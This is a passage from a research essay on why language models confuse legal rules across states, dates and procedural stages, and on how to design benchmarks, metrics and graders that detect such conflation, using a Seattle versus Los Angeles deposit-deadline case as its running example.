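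The team then copied the internal state for Ronaldo's name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. This made the 2010 club more likely and the 2020 club less likely, while clubs from other years hardly changed. At least in these cases, the models had stored the facts together with their dates.

Damage to this process can produce an error that looks just like conflation. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) located a few attention heads, the units that carry out attention, that responded to years. Disabling one of these heads in Phi-3-mini lowered the average probability of the correct dated fact from 35.4% to 26.0% and hardly changed results on timeless facts. In Llama 2, the probability fell from 29.7% to 25.6%. The models often shifted to an answer from another year, such as a different South Korean president, which shows that they still had the facts but had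 partly lost the ability to select the right one.

This shows that selection can fail, but not that such failures cause the errors lawyers see. Niwa and colleagues studied only prompts that the models answered correctly, and Park and colleagues caused the failures themselves. Both teams examined years, so it is unknown whether models use a state or a stage of a court case to select a rule in the same way.

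Models also have to keep track of pairs in their input. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can answer who loves pie. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a model gives Ann and pie the same internal tag and looks for the matching tag when it answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that nine models of different sizes combined several methods. One relies on a pair's position in the list. With 20 pairs, this method worked well for those at the beginning and end of the list, but for those in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour. The models compensated by using the words themselves.

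If models keep track of rules the way they keep track of pies, a model that has read the deposit rules of twenty states should be more likely to mix up those in the middle of the list. No legal test has checked this. The CrossLex matching questions come closest, but they involve only three places, and a model has to remember which conclusion belongs to which legal system because the question doesn't include that information. Wrong answers could therefore come from missing conditions or from a lost link, and either could explain why models do worse on matching questions than on questions about one system.

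### The argument from reminders

The best evidence that models fail to use legal knowledge they have is an argument with three premises:

1. Models answer isolated questions about the rules correctly.
2. The same models fail on cases that those rules govern.
3. They do better after a reminder that contains no rule.

Part of the failure therefore comes from how models use what they know, rather than from missing knowledge. Huang and colleagues' study of Chinese civil law provides the evidence for all three premises.

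The first premise is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a rule in a two-option test is easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text and 74% in the reverse direction, but that models generally did no worse on reverse questions when they could choose from a list. Similarly, *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes a test called evolveQA, in which models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words. A model that scores well on two-option questions can therefore tell the old law from the new, but may not be able to cite the old law.

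The second premise holds up better, since the same models did well on new-law cases in the same format. Old article numbers may still be harder to recall, as rare facts were in Calderon and colleagues' study. It is also unclear what score would count as good, because two judges might cite different provisions. Huang and colleagues did not give the cases to lawyers, so we don't know how often a person with the same facts and no reminder would overlook the old law. Yang and colleagues also report no human score for their matching questions. Without human scores, the results can't show that the problem is peculiar to models, though they can still show that a model failed to use information it had.

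The third premise does most of the work. A model could hardly guess the right article of a repealed statute, so if it cites that article after a reminder that names no law, it must have learned it beforehand. One way to estimate how much of the failure this explains is to compare the gain from the reminder with the gap between old-law and new-law cases:

share of gap closed = (old-law score with reminder − old-law score without) / (new-law score − old-law score without).

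Among the nine models, this share is highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at (0.474 − 0.135) / (0.843 − 0.135), or 48%, and lowest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 12%. The median is 39%. With the longer reminder, Claude's share rises only to 18%, while Qwen3-80B's reaches 63%.

For most of these models, then, a substantial part of the gap comes from failing to use knowledge they have. The argument supports a much weaker conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, which may have lacked the old articles or may have known them and needed a stronger prompt. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. The argument fails for some models that answer without reasoning first, such as the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which scored 0.035 with no reminder, 0.035 with the short one and 0.041 with the long one.

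The estimate could also be too high if the word "retroactivity" simply pushes models towards old law. That would still show that the model could recall the old articles, but not that it had worked out when they apply. The reminder would have indicated which period's law governs, instead of just prompting the model to check.

### How far the conclusion extends

The Vietnamese results support the same argument outside the courtroom, and in one respect more cleanly, because Phan and Nguyen kept the format the same, asking for the province in the model's own words both with and without a date. However, a date supplies the value of the condition, while a reminder only prompts the model to look for one. The research on cultural questions also fits, since the models used their local knowledge only when something in the prompt pointed to the culture.

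This is less certain for the law of different places, because Huang and colleagues studied only time and leave open whether models have a similar bias about jurisdiction. A direct test would ask a model for Washington's deposit rule by name, then describe a Seattle tenant's problem, then repeat the problem with a reminder to check which state's law applies.

In medicine, much of the evidence points to missing knowledge instead. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy fell sharply when questions asked what an earlier edition of a guideline had recommended. The questions stated the year, so the models did not have to infer the period. Bazerbachi and colleagues also named the guideline, but still got mostly wrong answers about non-American guidelines until they supplied the text.

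The same is true of Medicaid. Feng's questions specified the state, the group and the date, yet both models got more than 70% of the income limits for parents wrong. A reminder that limits differ by state would have added nothing that the questions hadn't already made clear.

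## How to test for conflation

A test for conflation has to show which rule a model used, because a model can reach the right conclusion with the wrong law. For example, if a tenant moves out on 10 March under an agreement that runs to 31 March, her landlord has until 30 April to return the deposit in Seattle, but only until 31 March in Los Angeles. If the test question is whether the landlord is late on 5 May, a model that applies California's rule to the Seattle flat will still be marked correct, because the answer is yes in both cities.

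### What ordinary benchmarks leave out

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks from 36 sources. In one task, the model decides whether a contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, or under the common law of contracts. The prompt explains the difference and describes a deal, such as Alice selling Bob her bike for $50. The model has to apply the rule it is given, but doesn't have to work out which state's law governs.

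Only five of LegalBench's 162 tasks require a model to recall rules. Guha and colleagues stress that such questions need to specify the jurisdiction. This makes the questions fair, but it also tells the model which jurisdiction's rules to apply. Of the 162 tasks, 112 offer only two answers, so it is hard to tell from a wrong answer what caused the error.

For tasks about the outcome of a case, Guha and colleagues grade the model's conclusion and its explanation separately. Misstating the rule counts as an error in the explanation, but the prompt specifies the rule, so this mainly checks whether the model stuck to it.

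Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard for these tasks, with 88.56% on 13 October 2026. Nine other models scored within 1.6 points of it. Two models with the same score could still differ widely in how often they confuse two states' laws.

A benchmark can cover several countries without testing for conflation. *Multi-Legal-Bench* uses court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, and takes its answers from the courts' own registries. Each question shows one country's decision and offers only that country's labels. For a Dutch decision, the options are a judgment and an advisory opinion, so the model can't choose a Polish category even if it confuses the two systems. The scoring program counts any reply that matches none of the labels as an error, without distinguishing conflation from other mistakes.

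### One case in several versions

A better test keeps the facts fixed and changes one condition at a time. The first step is to find rules that differ and write facts that lead to different outcomes under them. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker did this for damages, hearsay and agreements not to compete with a former employer, writing 8 to 12 sets of facts for each subject.

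Doyle and Tucker tested models on rules that most states follow, rules that few states follow, and hypothetical rules that no state has. Models did best on the majority rules and worst on the minority ones. If unfamiliarity alone caused the errors, the hypothetical rules should have been hardest. Doyle and Tucker suggest that common rules may interfere with uncommon ones that contradict them. But a hypothetical rule can contradict the common rule too, so this doesn't fully explain why the minority rules were harder than the hypothetical ones.

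For the deposit case, the question should ask for the landlord's deadline rather than whether he is late. The date is more informative because the two states count from different days. A model that applies California's rule to the Seattle flat will answer 31 March, and one that applies Washington's former 21-day limit will answer 21 April. A model could also reach 21 April by combining California's 21 days with Washington's starting point, so the question should ask for the provision as well.

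The next step is to write the versions. The table shows a possible set.

| Version | Facts | Correct deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Flat in Seattle, 2026 | 30 April |
| Different place | Flat in Los Angeles, 2026 | 31 March |
| Different date | Flat in Seattle, 2011 | 14 April |
| Control | Flat in Spokane, also in Washington | 30 April |
| Control | Flat in Seattle, landlord lives in Los Angeles | 30 April |
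| Scope missing | No city or state | Depends on the state |
| Wrong scope | Flat in Seattle, but the tenant asks for her deadline "under California law" | 30 April, under Washington law |

The controls change something that should not affect the answer. The second control is harder because it mentions Los Angeles, which could lead a model to apply California's rule. Other controls could change the question's layout or add an irrelevant statute. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that legal models struggle to distinguish useful citations from misleading ones and are affected by superficial formatting.

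The wrong-scope version tests whether the model corrects a mistaken premise. The 2025 study comparing legal research tools with lawyers accidentally included such a question, and most participants noticed the mistake.

Testing whether a model confuses procedural stages requires a different case. If a tenant claims that her landlord had no reason to keep her deposit, but she has no evidence, her case should normally survive a motion to dismiss but not a motion for summary judgment. A suitable control would change only the judge's name, which shouldn't affect the answer.

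Testers can also repeat the original question word for word to see how often the model's answer changes by chance. Asking directly for each state's rule shows whether missing knowledge could explain an error.

### What to measure

The test needs at least four measures. The first is accuracy, calculated separately for each place, date or stage. The second is how often the answer changes when it should, as between Seattle and Los Angeles. The third is how often it changes when it shouldn't, as between Seattle and Spokane. The last is the share of errors that would have been correct in another scope:

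share = errors that match another scope's answer / all errors.

The table shows why one measure is not enough. It describes four invented models that answer multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, one of which is the other city's answer.

| Invented model | Accuracy, Seattle | Accuracy, Los Angeles | Changes when it should | Changes when it shouldn't | Errors matching the other city |
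|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | No errors |
| Always uses California law | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Swaps the two states | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 33% |

The model that always uses California law averages 50%, which looks like partial knowledge unless each city is scored separately. The model that swaps the states changes its answer every time it should, but it is never right. Counting the pairs in which both answers are correct is therefore also useful. The guessing model would get both right in only about 6% of pairs.

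Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, used similar measures for Chinese criminal law. They changed facts that matter, such as whether an act was intentional, and checked whether the model changed the statutes it listed. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 for changing its answer and 0.69 for choosing the correct statutes. The second score is needed because the first counts any change, even from a right answer to a wrong one.

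They also added misleading material that should not have affected the answer, but GPT-5.2 kept the same answer only 5.7% of the time. This test is much harsher than moving a flat from Seattle to Spokane, because the additions were deliberate attacks and the formula counts even one extra statute in the list as a change.

Another part of the study shows that a model can choose the wrong statutes without confusing similar offences. Chen, Cai and colleagues grouped offences that are easy to confuse, such as theft and fraud. When a case involved one of these groups, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the right statutes 58.6% of the time. It left out a correct statute in 39.4% of cases, but wrongly chose a similar one in only 6.4%.

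### How many errors the test needs

Suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. In each question, one of the three wrong options is the other jurisdiction's answer. If the model's errors were random, it would choose that option about 33 times. Suppose it chooses it 60 times.

This doesn't mean that conflation caused 60% of the errors, because some guesses would have landed there anyway. Let *c* be the share of errors that conflation caused, and suppose that the rest were random. The share that lands on the other jurisdiction's answer, *S*, is then

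*S* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / 3.

If *S* is 0.6, *c* is 0.4. Conflation would then explain 40 of the 100 errors. The other 60 would be guesses, 20 of which would land on the same option by chance.

A smaller test could still detect a share of 60%. With 26 errors, random guessing would put 14 or more on the other jurisdiction's answer only about 2.5% of the time. If the true share were 60%, the count would reach 14 about 80% of the time. Distinguishing a share of 40% from one of a third takes about 400 errors.

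These figures are error counts, so a more accurate model must be asked more questions to reach them. A model that gets a third of its answers wrong produces 26 errors in 78 questions. A model that is right 95% of the time needs 520 questions to produce 26 errors and about 8,000 to produce 400. The questions must also be reasonably independent. Ten versions of the same deposit case can repeat one mistake ten times, so they provide much less evidence than questions on ten separate legal issues.

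The calculation also assumes all three wrong options are equally tempting. A real California deadline may look more plausible than two invented ones, even to a model that knows nothing about California. One solution is to take all the wrong options from real state laws. If the errors still cluster on California's answer, plausibility is a weaker explanation. But every wrong option would then be some state's rule, so the test would measure a bias toward California law in particular rather than conflation in general.

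Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but they have no fixed rate of chance matches, so the test's designers would have to estimate one. Feng did this by checking each wrong Medicaid limit against other possible sources.

### Scoring the whole legal argument

In a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kuzma wants AI systems to produce a structured record of the argument behind an answer instead of the bare answer. The record would contain the elements that affect whether a conclusion holds: its context and sources, which authorities outrank others, what could defeat the argument, the burden of proof, the procedure, the dates on which the law was valid, and the language. Evaluators would check the record against the requirements of the jurisdiction concerned.

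In mathematical terms, scoring only the conclusion is a projection, which reduces a record with many fields to one of them. The projection is many-to-one, because different records can end in the same conclusion. In the deposit case, these records all lead to the conclusion that the landlord is late on 5 May:

| Law | Days | Counted from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, current | 30 | End of the agreement | 30 April |
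| California, current | 21 | Day she leaves | 31 March |
| Washington, 2011 | 14 | End of the agreement | 14 April |

If the scorer keeps only the answer "late", nobody can tell which record produced it. An argument may receive full marks even if it rests on a repealed rule or one that isn't available at that stage of the case.

Kuzma derives 14 criteria for judging the fields of the record. The proposal also describes how the task differs between legal systems, which have different requirements for a valid argument. An AI system that finds no valid argument in a jurisdiction should report that none exists, so the approach allows for justified refusals.

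Kuzma has applied the framework only qualitatively, to documented failures of legal AI and to actions by regulators and other authorities. No model has been scored, and there is no evidence yet that two lawyers using the 14 criteria would give the same answer similar marks. A model might also reach its conclusion first and fill in a plausible record afterwards. Changing the facts would help reveal this. If the record then names Washington law but the deadline stays at 31 March, the stated law did not determine the answer.

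*The AI Barrister Flight Simulator* proposes to automate some of this checking. It links statutes, cases and legal tests in a database, and a program compares the model's reasoning with those links. Its tasks include questions restricted to one jurisdiction and questions that depend on time. This could save experts from marking every answer, but they would still have to check the database for errors.

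### Experts, expiry dates and leaks

Writing and checking the questions takes a lot of expert time. For CrossLex, two legally trained people reviewed each of the 6,149 final questions. If each review took ten minutes, which is only a guess, the reviews would have taken about 2,050 hours, not counting the questions they rejected.

Court registries provide ready-made answers, but these can be poor. In one French task in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, the registry had labelled 165 documents "other", although many were ordinary judgments in substance. These documents made up 21% of the task and no model got more than 2.4% of them right, so much of the task's apparent difficulty came from the registry's labels. Official tables of figures are a better source of questions that take little work to write. For example, one table of Medicaid limits gives an answer for every state.

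Test answers can also go out of date. The answer to "How long does a landlord in Seattle have?" changes whenever the legislature changes the deadline. Asking about a tenancy that ended on a specific date, such as in March 2026, normally avoids this problem. It still makes sense to store each answer with the dates the rule was in force, and to check for retroactive changes before reusing the test.

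A test question can also contain its own answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* includes a simple program that searches each decision for the names of the possible labels, and it identified the form of Dutch decisions 96% of the time. With those names hidden, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than guessing between two options. Claude Sonnet 5's score hardly changed, so a high score on the original questions could have come from either reading the label or understanding the document.

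In a test for conflation, the leak is more likely to be a clue about place. A question meant to have no scope may contain a dollar sign or the American spelling "labor", and an option that cites "RCW" points to Washington. Yang and colleagues used lists of forbidden terms to keep such clues out of CrossLex. Running a simple word-matching program on the finished questions would show whether any clues remain.

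Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found can inflate scores on tax law. In a test for conflation, it can also make a model look worse. A model that has memorised a published question about Los Angeles may repeat the answer when a new test moves the same facts to Seattle. The error would look like confusion between two states' laws when it actually came from memorising the earlier question.

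Writing new facts and keeping them private reduces the risk of memorisation. Hypothetical rules like Doyle and Tucker's also help, since a model is unlikely to have seen them before. Testers can also look for signs of memorisation by comparing a model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cutoff. *Multi-Legal-Bench* found no such signs. Two models that could not have seen the decisions from 2025 lost about as much accuracy on them as the other models did.

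### When another model marks the answers

Researchers often use a second model to grade answers, because paying lawyers to grade thousands of them is expensive. But the grading model may itself default to one jurisdiction's law, and giving it an answer key does not always correct this.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 models as judges. Each judge received a question and had to mark a candidate answer against a reference answer. The researchers then replaced the reference with a false answer. A judge that followed its instructions would accept candidates that matched the false answer and reject those that matched the true one.

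On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the candidates matched the new reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. With more plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points with the random replacements and 1.3 with the more plausible ones. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem for the weaker judges.

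A judge model that takes California's rule to be the general one could therefore reject "30 April" for the Seattle flat, even with that date in the answer key. Its mistakes would lower the Seattle score but not the Los Angeles score, so the tested model would seem to favour California. Unlike the replacement answers in the experiment, a legal answer key is true, so it agrees with what a judge model that knows the law would expect. The risk is greatest with little-known or recently changed rules, and a test for conflation needs many of those.

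Other comparisons give reasons for caution. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test in which models write appeal judgments, compared an AI judge with four legal experts on 50 cases. Their chance-corrected agreement on categorical predictions was only 0.45. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave consistently higher marks than the official examiners and overlooked many weaknesses they had found.

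If a test asks for a date and a section number, an ordinary program can do most of the marking, but it can make mistakes. An earlier version of *Multi-Legal-Bench* marked Czech answers wrong if they contained accents, and five of seven models had used the normal Czech spelling. Scores for one task ranged from 0.3% to 74.8% before the correction and from 69.8% to 93.1% after it. An error like this affects a single country and can easily be mistaken for a model's ignorance of that country's law. Someone should read a sample of the answers marked wrong from every scope before drawing conclusions.

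### Credit for asking or refusing

When a question names no state, the best reply may be to ask which one applies. Most legal benchmarks can't reward that. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that in almost all of them the right answer is among the options and every error counts the same, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research in which models filled in missing facts without saying so 41.1% of the time.

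Tests that give credit for asking clarifying questions can score the same reply differently. Suppose a model answers, "In California, the deadline is 31 March. Other states differ, so which one are you in?" *AbstentionBench* (2025) defines asking for clarification as an appropriate response to an incomplete question, so this reply should pass. *LexPilot* (2026), which tests legal advice in Chinese civil cases, sorts replies into direct predictions and requests for missing facts, and classifies a reply that does both by its more prominent part. Under that rule, the California reply could count as a direct prediction and fail. A test for conflation should pass it, because it says which state the deadline applies to.

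Credit should also depend on whether the model already had the information it needed. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies this to retrieved documents. In one example, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the supplied passage states only that the court may do so. The preferred reply explains this, and a refusal ranks below it. If the researchers remove the relevant passages, a refusal ranks above even a fluent answer.

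The same approach works for scope. A model should earn credit for asking where the tenant lives if the question names no place, but not if it already mentions Seattle. Including both versions of the question prevents a model from scoring well by asking every time.

The marks can also make guessing unattractive. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a clarifying question earns none, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with probability *p* of being right gains from answering only if

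*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If *k* is 0, the model scores best by always answering, even when it is unsure, but if *k* is 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *k* should reflect the harm a wrong answer could do, so it might be higher for a deadline to sue than for a deposit's due date.

A combined score can still hide the fact that a model asks too often. It is clearer to also report how often the model asks for the place when it has already been given, and how often it answers without knowing the place or saying whose law it is using.
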